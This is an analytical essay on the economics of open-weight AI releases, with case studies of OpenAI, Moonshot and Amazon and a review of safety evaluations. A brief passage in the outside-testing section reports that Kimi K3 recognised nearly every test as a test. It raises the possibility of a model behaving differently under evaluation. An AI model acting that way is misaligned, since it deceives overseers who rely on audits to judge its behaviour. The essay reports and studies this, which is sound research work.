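Lerner and Tirole's argument is the closest to premise 1, although it is made in words, without a formal model. In it, a company has a product that trails the leader and earns little. The company releases the code and sets up rules for an open project, outside programmers decide whether to contribute, and the company then tries to sell more of its related products. They conclude that such a company is particularly tempted to open its code, and suggest Netscape's release of its browser code in 1998 as a possible example.

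The gain depends on the release attracting an active project, which isn't automatic. Netscape first proposed a licence that would have let it turn parts of the shared code back into a private product, and had to replace that licence after the project ran into severe difficulties. Lerner and Tirole don't rule out a leader opening its product, but it would need a much larger gain elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues built a formal model with three players: an incumbent developer, a deployer that adapts AI models into a product for users, and an entrant with a competing model. In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. In the second period, the entrant arrives with a low fee, both developers state their terms, and the deployer picks one.

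Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. It also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt, because the deployer can reuse the incumbent's published tools and information. The deployer's experience helps the incumbent keep the deployer, because it only applies to the incumbent's model. The incumbent keeps the deployer if kQ ≥ η, where Q is first-period use, k is how much the deployer learns from each unit of use, and η is the incumbent's openness. The table applies the paper's formulas to the values from one of its illustrations, in which full openness is 1.5.

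| Strength of learning (k) | Name of strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Customer in second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | Harvest | High | 1.5 | Lost to entrant |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | Defend | High | 0.32 to 0.42 | Kept |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | Dominate | Low | 1.14 to nearly 1.5 | Kept |

When learning is weak, the incumbent would have to give up too much to keep the customer, so it opens fully and earns what it can immediately. When learning is somewhat stronger, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and the incumbent restricts openness to make switching less attractive. When learning is stronger still, a low fee builds up so much experience that the incumbent can be quite open.

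Like a trailing developer, the company in the Harvest case has little future revenue to protect, so it loses little by opening its model. But it is the only seller in the first period, and Xu and colleagues assume that the two AI models are equally capable. The company is therefore a market incumbent, and we can't infer from its choice how being technically behind affects the decision to open. The entrant also opens fully, but only because the game ends after the second period, leaving it no later competition to fear.

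The result also depends on the developer still collecting its fee after opening its model. Xu and colleagues have in mind companies like Alibaba, which publishes Qwen and also sells access to it. Their analysis leaves out other hosts, who could take the published weights and undercut that service. Losing revenue to these hosts is the main cost of opening for a leader, so the analysis probably understates how much a leader would resist opening.

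Qiu and colleagues model how a regulator's definition of "open source" would affect two companies, a "generalist" that makes a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it. The regulator announces how open a model must be to avoid a penalty. The companies then bargain over how to share revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist chooses how much to improve it. Without regulation, a generalist with a high-performing model prefers to keep it closed, because it can earn plenty without the specialist's help. A generalist with a weaker model may partly open it so that the specialist can make it worth buying.

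The trade-off is easiest to see by starting from a closed model and asking what happens to the generalist's payoff if it opens slightly. For a fixed split of revenue, the payoff changes in proportion to

(δ − c)(1 − δ)/2 − α(1 + δ − ε − c)

Here α is the model's initial performance, δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is its reputational gain from openness, and c is the cost of hosting. The first part is what the specialist's extra work is worth to the generalist. The second part is what the generalist gives up or spends, and it grows with α. If δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01, the generalist gains from a small degree of openness only when α is below about 0.09.

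Part of that cost is preparing an open release, which includes documentation and managing safety risks. Qiu and colleagues assume this expense rises with the model's performance. If the generalist could skip this work entirely, the limit on α would rise from about 0.09 to about 0.31. They don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their equations. It bears on premise 3 because a developer that saves on preparation has reason to open more capable models.

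The model includes no rival developer, so α measures how good an AI model is, not whether it trails another. Premise 1 follows only if we also assume that a trailing AI model earns as little as a weak one. A high-performing developer in the model also has little reason to open its AI model, unless the bargain leaves it with no revenue from a closed one or a regulator's penalty is large enough.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) treats a language model as an input to many other products. It considers a technology firm that has a model at least as good as the best open one and owns some of the businesses that could use such a model. In each period, the firm can open its model permanently or keep it closed and set a price for access. Other businesses then choose between the firm's model and the open alternative. Models improve with use, and an open model improves through everyone's use.

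The firm opens its model if its lead over the open alternative is small, and keeps it closed once the lead passes a threshold. Firms that own a moderate share of the relevant products are the most willing to open. A firm with few products of its own gains little from a better model and prefers to sell access, while one that owns most of the relevant products can improve the model without much help. Even with a tiny lead, the firm stays closed if outsiders contribute too little to improving the model.

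No closed model in Habibi's theory is better than the firm's own, so the firm is in a sense a leader. His theory therefore predicts that a leader will open its model if it is only slightly ahead and has a fair number of products that would benefit. It also changes what "behind" should mean, because a real developer might trail the closed frontier by months and still be well ahead of every open model. Habibi's reasoning would give that developer a reason to stay closed.

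He also looked at 86 actual models, using their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge marked out of 100. For every 10 points a model scored above the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. This fits the theory but doesn't establish the cause, because companies with better models may also differ in their funding, products and views about safety. In the same data, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely than other companies to open a model with the same lead. These three companies also have many products that could use an open model.

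Habibi tested whether openness brings outside help by studying the release of LLaMA, which Meta made available to researchers on 24 February 2023. He compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of about 4,800 contributors to popular projects outside AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and period. Activity had already begun to rise before the release, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after it. When he ended the analysis before GPT-4 came out, the increase was smaller but still present.

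The study supports the idea that an open release stimulates research, but it can't establish how much Meta gained. Habibi left out Meta's own employees and didn't measure whether the outside work improved Meta's models or products. Public code contributions rose among academics but did not clearly change among industry researchers. If companies kept their improvements private, Meta would have had less to learn from them.

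### Harm that the developer doesn't pay for

These four works can help explain why a company opens its model, but not whether it should, because none of them includes harm to outsiders. Xu and colleagues add up companies' profits and consumers' benefits, and Qiu and colleagues say that a regulator would have to consider safety risks separately. The firm in Habibi's model maximises profit, and Lerner and Tirole discuss welfare in terms of access to software and incentives to innovate.

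Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, does include such harm. In his notation, a private laboratory maximises π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the total harm over time and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. Society bears all of J. He mostly analyses which policy is best for society, and doesn't examine how the laboratory's choice changes with its technical position. Models of AI races do cover how competition affects caution, but mostly while companies are still developing their systems.

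In the revenue example, the trailing developer gains $0.46 billion by opening its model. If it bears 10% of any harm, Commey's formula implies that opening is worthwhile until the release adds $4.6 billion of expected harm. The leader would lose $3.5 billion by opening its model, so it wouldn't do so even if the release were harmless.

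## Which developers open their models, and when

If Premise 1 is right, a company will open its best model when it earns little from selling access and expects to gain elsewhere, and a leader will keep its best model closed. OpenAI, Moonshot and Amazon are useful test cases because they were in quite different positions when they published strong models.

### OpenAI returns to open weights

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, mainly citing concerns about misuse, and then published them. A year later, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy*, it began selling access to GPT-3 through an API. It published no more language model weights until 2025. RedMonk argues that companies closed their models partly to create a scarcity they could charge for. OpenAI's timing is consistent with that argument, since it stopped publishing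 weights when it began selling access to its models.

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy". He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that it was "not our current highest priority", according to Fortune (2025). By early April the company had announced an open model, and on 5 August it published gpt-oss in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model.

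OpenAI was not trailing other developers when it released its open gpt-oss models in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model performs about as well as o4-mini, one of the company's cheaper closed models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. However, its most recent open language model before gpt-oss was GPT-2.

Altman said that without an OpenAI release, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He said this was not the only factor but that it "loomed large" (NDTV). OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) describes AI models as a form of soft power, cites the White House's support for open weights, and mentions governments that can't send their data abroad. Demand from customers may have mattered as much as competition from DeepSeek. One industry figure told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI could not complete some projects because its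 models ran only in the cloud, while clients wanted to run part of the work in their own data centres or on devices.

The release of gpt-oss threatened some of OpenAI's own sales. In Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, Lambert estimated that running the larger model would cost at most a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o4-mini. He suggested that OpenAI might have accepted the loss because it expected GPT-5 to win the expensive end of the market, or because it decided that ChatGPT's huge user base mattered more than sales to developers.

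The earlier revenue example shows how a leader can profit from this kind of release. A leader with $10 billion in access sales lost $4 billion by opening its best model. If it instead opens a weaker model that competes with only a tenth of those sales, and again loses 40% of the sales affected, it loses $0.4 billion. A gain of $0.5 billion elsewhere would then leave it $0.1 billion better off.

OpenAI limited the harm to its business in other ways too. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, noted that gpt-oss used only publicly known design components, so rivals learned little about OpenAI's best models (Goldman). Customers who wanted image input or built-in tools still had to use the API. According to GeekWire, the open licence also gave OpenAI a new sales channel, because Amazon could offer gpt-oss to its cloud customers without going through Microsoft, OpenAI's exclusive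 cloud partner for its API.

Competition seems to have pushed OpenAI towards openness even though it was ahead, so trailing developers aren't the only ones who respond to this pressure. This is consistent with premise 1, which is about how much developers gain relative to each other.

### Moonshot publishes its best model

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that K3 generally beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the company's own tests but lost to Claude Fable 5. In outside rankings, K3 was close to the frontier on some tests and well behind it on others. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that the testing company Vals AI had placed it second overall at launch, but in September RedMonk found it tenth on the Vals Index v2, which uses longer practical tasks.

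Three days after the announcement, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. It planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, and RedMonk's September survey included K3 among the open models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that opening a model lets a company use "all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. He expected large hosting companies such as Databricks to offer K3.

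The shortage in July can't have caused the decision, because Moonshot had already scheduled the weights' release when it announced the model. It had also opened K3's predecessor, K2, a year earlier. Chan's argument is more convincing if it refers to a lasting shortage of computing power. American export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since 2022, so Moonshot could expect trouble serving a popular model. Krywko notes that the controls don't fully explain why Chinese developers open their models, though in Chan's view limited computing power makes the strategy more attractive.

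Moonshot could also keep selling subscriptions and API access after others began hosting K3. It was reportedly seeking $2 billion from investors at a valuation of about $30 billion, before a possible Hong Kong stock listing. Wide use of K3 could have helped it raise that money even if most users paid Moonshot nothing.

Moonshot's licence for K3, with its separate agreement for large resellers, was stricter than its licence for K2. As its models improved, the company had more revenue to protect and began protecting some of it. But two licences are too few to establish a trend, and higher training costs could also explain the change.

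Moonshot still published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, when the capability lag was only 64 days. A company that opens models only while it is far behind would have been more tempted to keep this one closed.

### Amazon changes course

Amazon announced its first in-house model, Titan, in April 2023, Nova in December 2024 and Nova 2 a year later, all of them closed. At Nova's launch, chief executive Andy Jassy stressed the cost of computing, speed and a choice of models, according to Fortune (2024). Amazon's cloud customers could use Nova when it was cheap enough, or a competitor's model when Nova wasn't good enough. That was a workable business for a trailing developer, and Nova 2 had about 50,000 customers by June 2026.

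That month Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on models and chips, said its models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work. The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he hoped Amazon would catch up within a year. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight text model for programming and other long tasks. DeSantis said it was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but close to them, and better than the best models of a few months earlier (Gillin 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*).

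Amazon's staff mostly attributed the decision to demand. Amazon (2026) wrote that customers wanted the control that comes with running a model on their own hardware or training it on their own data. Ron Diamant, a vice president in its chip division, called the lack of an open model from an American company of Amazon's standing "a miss in the market" (CNA's *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference*). DeSantis told CNBC that customers were unsure about the security and regulation of foreign models and whether they would keep access to them (Anews).

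Matt Wood, Amazon's chief AI and technology officer for cloud services, told GeekWire that there was no competitive American open model, in an interview that AI Central's *Amazon Endorses Open Weight* reproduces in part. This was an exaggeration. On DeepSWE, a test of programming tasks, Amazon itself scored Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, at 67.3, close to the 69.5 of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Inkling did better than GLM on one of Amazon's internal tests.

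Amazon's other motive was to promote its chips. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, and up to 2,200 on Trainium3SR, a faster system that Amazon launched the same day. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, promoted the model on X and complained that people were underestimating Amazon's chip business. That business was already earning revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026). Amazon plans to start selling Trainium chips to outside customers in 2027, and a good free model that runs fast on the chips helps advertise them.

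Ergo's licence gives Amazon some control over rival hosts. A company that sells access to models and belongs to a group earning more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Amazon. Without that condition, another large cloud company could offer Ergo for less than the $3 per million output tokens that Amazon charges. Smaller companies can build Ergo into commercial products for free, subject to rules on acceptable use.

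Amazon has kept Nova closed, although Wood no longer regards it as a frontier model. The company is therefore giving away its best model, Ergo, while charging for a weaker one. This makes sense for revenue, because Amazon could lose paying customers by opening Nova, whereas Ergo had none when it was released.

The earlier formula leaves out one possible cost. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Ergo draws customers away from Claude, Amazon could lose both cloud sales and some of the value of its investment. The gap in quality reduces this risk. On Amazon's internal programming test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Ergo 65.4, so customers with the hardest work still have a reason to pay for Claude.

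Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026), a Chinese business news report, attributes Amazon's decision to open Ergo to the mediocre results of its closed models and growing competition from open ones. Amazon was behind for all of the three and a half years it kept its models closed, so being behind cannot by itself explain the change. Its chip business had also grown, and an internal reorganisation had put the chip and model teams under DeSantis. The development effort that produced Ergo began about eleven months before its release, but Amazon hasn't disclosed when it decided to publish the weights.

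### Five other developers

DeepSeek has released open models more consistently than the other Chinese companies. It published V3 in December 2024, R1 the following month and V3.2 a year later (Artificial Ignorance's *AI Roundup 147*), and RedMonk still grouped it with the open-weight start-ups in September 2026.

Alibaba has been more selective. In 2025 it opened Qwen models of nearly every size but not the largest, Qwen3-Max, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. In 2026 it opened two versions of Qwen 3.8-Max, one with 27 billion parameters under a standard Apache licence and one with 2.4 trillion under a licence that restricts commercial use. Alibaba trailed the leading developers in both years, so its rank doesn't explain the change. It can profit from the small model through its cloud business, and the licence restrictions protect some of what it could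 earn from the large one.

The French company Mistral published its flagship, Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. Amazon's comparison of models lists its successor, Mistral Large 4, as open too. Mistral fits premise 1, though it is not Chinese and has no large cloud or chip business to support. An open flagship can also be well behind other open models. Mistral's scored 59.1 on DeepSWE, against 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

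Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and can cover their cost from hardware sales. It doesn't need Nemotron to be the best open model, because it also sells chips to people who run other developers' models. xAI has opened only its older models. In August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4, it published Grok 2.5. A developer in any market position loses little revenue if it waits to release a model until it is out of date.

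### Cases that don't fit

Amazon was behind with Titan and Nova but kept both closed, which is the clearest evidence against the simple version of premise 1, that developers open their models when they are behind. The formula fits this case better. A cloud company can win customers for a second-rate model by selling it cheaply through a service they already use, so it has revenue to lose by opening the model. Amazon may also have expected little benefit from opening Titan, because a weak free model attracts few users and does nothing for its developer's reputation.

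Google is a counterexample because it competes at the frontier with Gemini and also publishes Gemma, a family of smaller models that it trains partly on Gemini's outputs. Like gpt-oss, Gemma lets a leading developer serve people who want to run a model themselves. It can also familiarize programmers with the company's technology early on. An investor quoted by Tech Brew compared open models to the top of a sales funnel, since some developers who start with a free model later pay for something else.

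The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, opens its models without needing to sell anything alongside them. It has no access revenue to protect, so Premise 1 explains little about its decisions. Money still matters, though. GeekWire reports that Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation together provided $152 million for a national AI project that the institute leads. The institute may publish out of principle, but Nvidia benefits when people have more models to run on its chips.

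Releasing models openly in some form is common enough that a developer's rank predicts little about whether it does so. RedMonk tracked 96 models in September 2026 and classed 51% as open in some form. Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI all published open models in 2025. Google and Moonshot would look the same if the only test were whether a company has ever published weights.

### Other explanations

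Government support also helps explain why so many strong open models come from China and how start-ups there can afford to give them away. RedMonk mentions an $8 billion national investment fund that helps subsidise companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Government support doesn't explain why Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, or why Mistral and Amazon made similar choices outside China.

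Policy can also change what a release is worth to companies in another country. In late July 2026 White House officials raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. In November a congressional advisory commission recommended limiting new uses of these models in sensitive systems unless independent evaluators had checked the safeguards. Both made an American alternative more valuable, and DeSantis cited that kind of uncertainty when he explained Ergo. Amazon's weak position had not changed much since June, but the market for an American open model had probably grown.

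Chip shortages explain less about which developers open their models. A shortage gives Moonshot a reason to let others run its models, and could do the same for DeepSeek. But Amazon and Nvidia have chips to sell, so they want more people running models. Since a shortage and a surplus can both favour opening, we can infer little from a company's access to chips without knowing its business.

Nearly every company mentions customers' desire for control when explaining its open releases. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that organisations in fields such as health care and government want to know what data went into a model. Open weights meet only part of that demand, and Amazon hasn't published Ergo's training data. Nvidia's open letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, emphasises freedom from a single supplier and control over a company's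 own data. Nvidia would profit from more people running models themselves, but regulated customers were making similar requests before Ergo or K3 existed.

This demand is better seen as part of premise 1 than as a rival to it. Leaders also have customers who want control, but a leader would lose far more than a trailing developer by releasing its best model to satisfy them. OpenAI met the demand with a model at the level of o4-mini, while Moonshot did so with K3.

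Conviction is harder to test, because people rarely announce a principle that would cost their company a lot of money. Altman's remark about being on the wrong side of history sounds like a change of mind, but OpenAI then opened a model that put little of its revenue at risk. Anthropic says it objects to open models mainly because they lack safeguards, and it had not signed the July letter even after OpenAI and Google had. Its objection may be sincere, but it also suits a company that makes its money by selling access to its models. Better evidence of conviction would be a leading developer opening its best model, or a developer with little revenue refusing to open a popular one because it thought doing so was dangerous.

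Companies also copy each other. Lambert wrote in August 2025 that publishing large, strong models had become standard practice in China and that there was "a strength in numbers". If that's right, the releases by Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are not independent evidence, because one company's success may have persuaded the others. A Chinese start-up that kept its model closed would also now have to explain why to users who expect the weights.

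### Which models companies open

Whether a company trails its competitors is a poor predictor of whether it opens any model, but a better predictor of whether it opens its best one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, while Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and Amazon have opened theirs. Alibaba moved from closed to restricted, and Meta has changed its policy more than once. This pattern agrees with Habibi's earlier finding that the further a model was ahead of the best open one, the less likely its developer was to open it.

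Trailing and leading developers both open models that are weaker than the best closed ones. The scores below, from Amazon's comparison, show how much the gap depends on the task. Amazon ran many of the tests itself and took others from public leaderboards.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | FrontierSWE v2 | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
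| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 29.3 | 35.7 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 31.5 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 69.5 | 30.2 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 15.8 | 3.1 |

On DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both closed models, and Ergo beat one of them. On the other two tests, the best open model scored about half as high as the closed ones. Customers with ordinary programming work may see little reason to pay for a closed model, but those with harder work still see a reason to. A company that publishes K3.1 Pro or Ergo gives up less than the DeepSWE results alone suggest.

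One explanation for the record is that trailing developers open their best models because they have little revenue from selling access to lose. Another is that any company will open a model once customers can buy something clearly better, which for a leader means an older or smaller model and for a trailing developer may mean everything it has. The two explanations overlap because a better closed alternative is often the reason a model earns little. They predict different choices when a company has a good model with few customers or a mediocre model with many. Amazon had one of each in December 2026. It opened Ergo, the good model with few customers, and kept Nova, the mediocre one with many, closed. That favours revenue over quality as the explanation, although Amazon is a single company with unusually large related businesses.

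DeepSeek's R1 supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek released the model openly even though it was nearly as good as OpenAI's o1, and that quality alone would have been a reason to charge for it.

No developer has yet gone from trailing to clearly leading while keeping its best model open, so nobody knows whether a developer that took the lead would continue to release its best model. Moonshot would have a stronger reason to stop than Amazon, because it depends heavily on selling access, and it has already tightened its licence once. Amazon could stay open for longer, because it can earn money from chips and cloud services even when customers aren't paying for the model.

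## Whether trailing developers test their open models less

A company can open a strong model for sound commercial reasons and still test it thoroughly first. Premise 3 therefore depends on what trailing developers do before they publish weights: whether they test for dangerous abilities, whether they retest after training the model to misbehave, whether outsiders check the results, and what safeguards they add. The companies' own publications are imperfect evidence of this, since a company may keep its tests private. Outsiders' tests of the finished model avoid that problem, but they can't show what the developer knew when it set the release date.

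### What the developers published

Moonshot released a technical report with Kimi K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, compares K3's scores with those of closed models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers can use these scores to judge what they can do with K3, but a developer needs different tests to learn what an attacker could do with it. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited K3 after its release, writes that the model came with a government assessment of its capabilities but no audit of its tendencies, such as misaligned or manipulative behaviour. Moonshot may still have tested for these privately.

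Developers seem to rarely test open models after harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues could name only gpt-oss as having been tested this way, although Moonshot had already openly released K2 and DeepSeek had released R1. Thinking Machines, which is also behind the frontier, has since run a weaker version of the test on Inkling.

The case against DeepSeek is mostly about speed. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that DeepSeek released R1 as soon as the model was viable, with little regard for safety testing, and that this made the company look closer to the leaders than it was. He cites another commentator's observation that the R1 paper listed problems DeepSeek hadn't had time to fix, which it fixed later in R1-0528. This is decent evidence that DeepSeek rushed the release, but weaker evidence that it neglected safety testing, because a developer can leave ordinary flaws in a model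 and still have checked it for dangerous abilities.

Amazon assessed Ergo for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy, according to Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model*. An assessment of harmful content could include questions about weapons or hacking without measuring how much the model would help somebody who had removed its safeguards. A search of news coverage and research papers in early December found no report on Ergo's dangerous capabilities, though Amazon may have put such results in the model card that accompanies the weights.

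One would expect Amazon to have them, because its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers "severe risks that are unique to frontier AI models", and Amazon introduced Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model". International Business Times reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Ergo second among open models, so it isn't a minor release that a company might reasonably exempt.

### Amazon's closed models

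Amazon was also behind when it released its closed Nova models, and it published dangerous-capability tests for at least two of them. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, tested whether that model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with hacking, or with automating AI research. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, did the same for a later model. Two outside organisations, Nemesys Insights and METR, reviewed both evaluations.

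So being behind doesn't by itself stop a developer from testing a model and publishing the results. If Amazon never publishes comparable tests for Ergo, openness will seem the more likely reason. Amazon would then have published less testing for the model that needs it more, since Ergo is the stronger model and nobody can withdraw it.

It is too early to draw that conclusion. The Nova 2.0 Lite report came out in January 2026, about a month after Amazon announced the Nova 2 family. On 5 December, Ergo had been public for only four days. The two models also come from different parts of the company. A group called Amazon Nova Responsible AI wrote both Nova reports, and Amazon Frontier Model Research introduced Ergo. If a report on Ergo appears, it will matter whether Amazon ran the tests before releasing the model.

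Amazon discloses much less about its training data than about these tests. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *Amazon Transparency Report* gave the company credit for only four of the first 25 items, which concern data and computing. Amazon told the assessors that no third party had direct access to the data. This secrecy is a modest problem for Nova, because Amazon can monitor how people use it. It matters more for Ergo, whose training data also isn't public, because outsiders can't check whether Amazon filtered out dangerous text.

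### How dangerous was Kimi K3?

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published K3's weights, the UK government's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint test of K3's hacking ability. The test included two kinds of task (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory, to running any code. The last stage is the most serious because it lets an attacker take over the target.

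The second was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
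| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

K3 scored well below the frontier on both tests, but better than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model at hacking. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11.

Whether these results are reassuring depends on which models K3 is compared with. A developer that compares it with the best closed models can argue that K3 adds little, since four publicly released closed models had already completed the network attack. But the testers switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. For someone the closed services would refuse or ban, the relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2,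 and K3 was a clear improvement on that model.

K3's one complete attack in ten attempts is also more significant than it may seem. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. With a closed model that succeeds 70% of the time, an attacker needs only two attempts to reach the same chance. K3 is therefore slower and more expensive to use, which will deter some attackers but not others.

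Real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was built with a path to the goal. In a real company, repeated failures would give security staff more chances to notice the attack. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it access. The owners of such networks are outsiders in the sense of premise 2, so part of the risk from K3 falls on people other than Moonshot.

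The two institutes also combine results into an overall score, using a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. K3's overall score is less certain than those of other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and the institutes don't report training it to be a better attacker. Their results are probably closer to a minimum than to the worst case. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but K3 is much larger and was trained differently, so it's hard to guess how far below the worst case the results are.

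### Other outside tests

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy of K3 that the evaluators ran themselves. K3 did well on self-contained problems, including forging certificates and exploiting browsers, and was particularly good at extending partial access into a complete attack. This fits the government result, where K3 also started with partial access to the simulated network. K3 may therefore be most useful to attackers who have already broken into a system.

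AISI had earlier tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the strongest open model at hacking when it came out. The tests used narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks. Both models performed like closed models from several months before. AISI called this its first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Its evidence that the gap has narrowed therefore relies partly on internal tests from 2025, which are harder for others to check.

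An evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model supports the same conclusion. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on computer security, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but less capable than the leading American ones.

We can learn a lot about hacking from these evaluations, but much less about biology. A model can score well on scientific knowledge and still be unable to guide a novice through making a pathogen, while a model that scores poorly may be able to do so after somebody has trained it on laboratory protocols. The joint assessment of K3 didn't cover biology, so K3's weak hacking results aren't enough to conclude that the model was safe to publish.

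Anzen Research's work shows further difficulties with testing open models from outside. Some of its results on K3's refusals and knowledge reflected filters added by a hosting company, which don't apply when someone runs the weights directly. K3 also identified almost every test as a test. If a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, good behaviour during an audit is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Anzen's measures of misalignment and persuasion also changed several-fold between two configurations of the same model, so results from one configuration can't represent all the ways people will run it. Anzen is little known, but it has published its logs, which makes its work easier to check.

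### Haste, money or lower risk

The cases of K3 and R1 suggest, but don't prove, that trailing developers publish less extensive tests. Under premise 3, competition would be the cause. But the published record would look much the same if a developer lacked the money or staff to do more, or if its model didn't need more testing.

Trailing developers have a fairly clear reason to rush. Mowshowitz points out that Chinese developers look one day further behind for every day they don't release a model, and then appear to catch up when they do. Each week that testing delays a release therefore makes them look another week behind, and a leader with a released model doesn't face this pressure in the same way. Moonshot also had investors to impress before a stock listing it planned within six months.

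The dates for K3 are consistent with haste. Moonshot announced when it would publish the weights before the government results were out, and then had four days to react to them. But if Moonshot had already tested K3 privately and knew roughly what the governments would find, it would have had no reason to change the date. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese start-up under similar pressure can wait, at least briefly.

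Lack of money explains some omissions better than others. Removing refusals is cheap, so any company that can train a frontier-sized model can afford to do it and test the result. Measuring how far an expert could improve the model's dangerous skills, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, is much more expensive, and tests in biology need specialists whom a small company may struggle to hire. A shortage of specialists could explain why Moonshot or DeepSeek hadn't done the same, but not a gap at Amazon, which has plenty of money and has shown with Nova that it knows how to run these tests.

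The joint test supports the third explanation, that the model was less dangerous. A safety-minded developer wouldn't spend as much effort on K3 as on a model that could take over a browser with half of the flaws it was given. But someone has to run the test to learn that a model is less dangerous. K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, so anyone who judged its hacking ability from those scores would have overestimated it.

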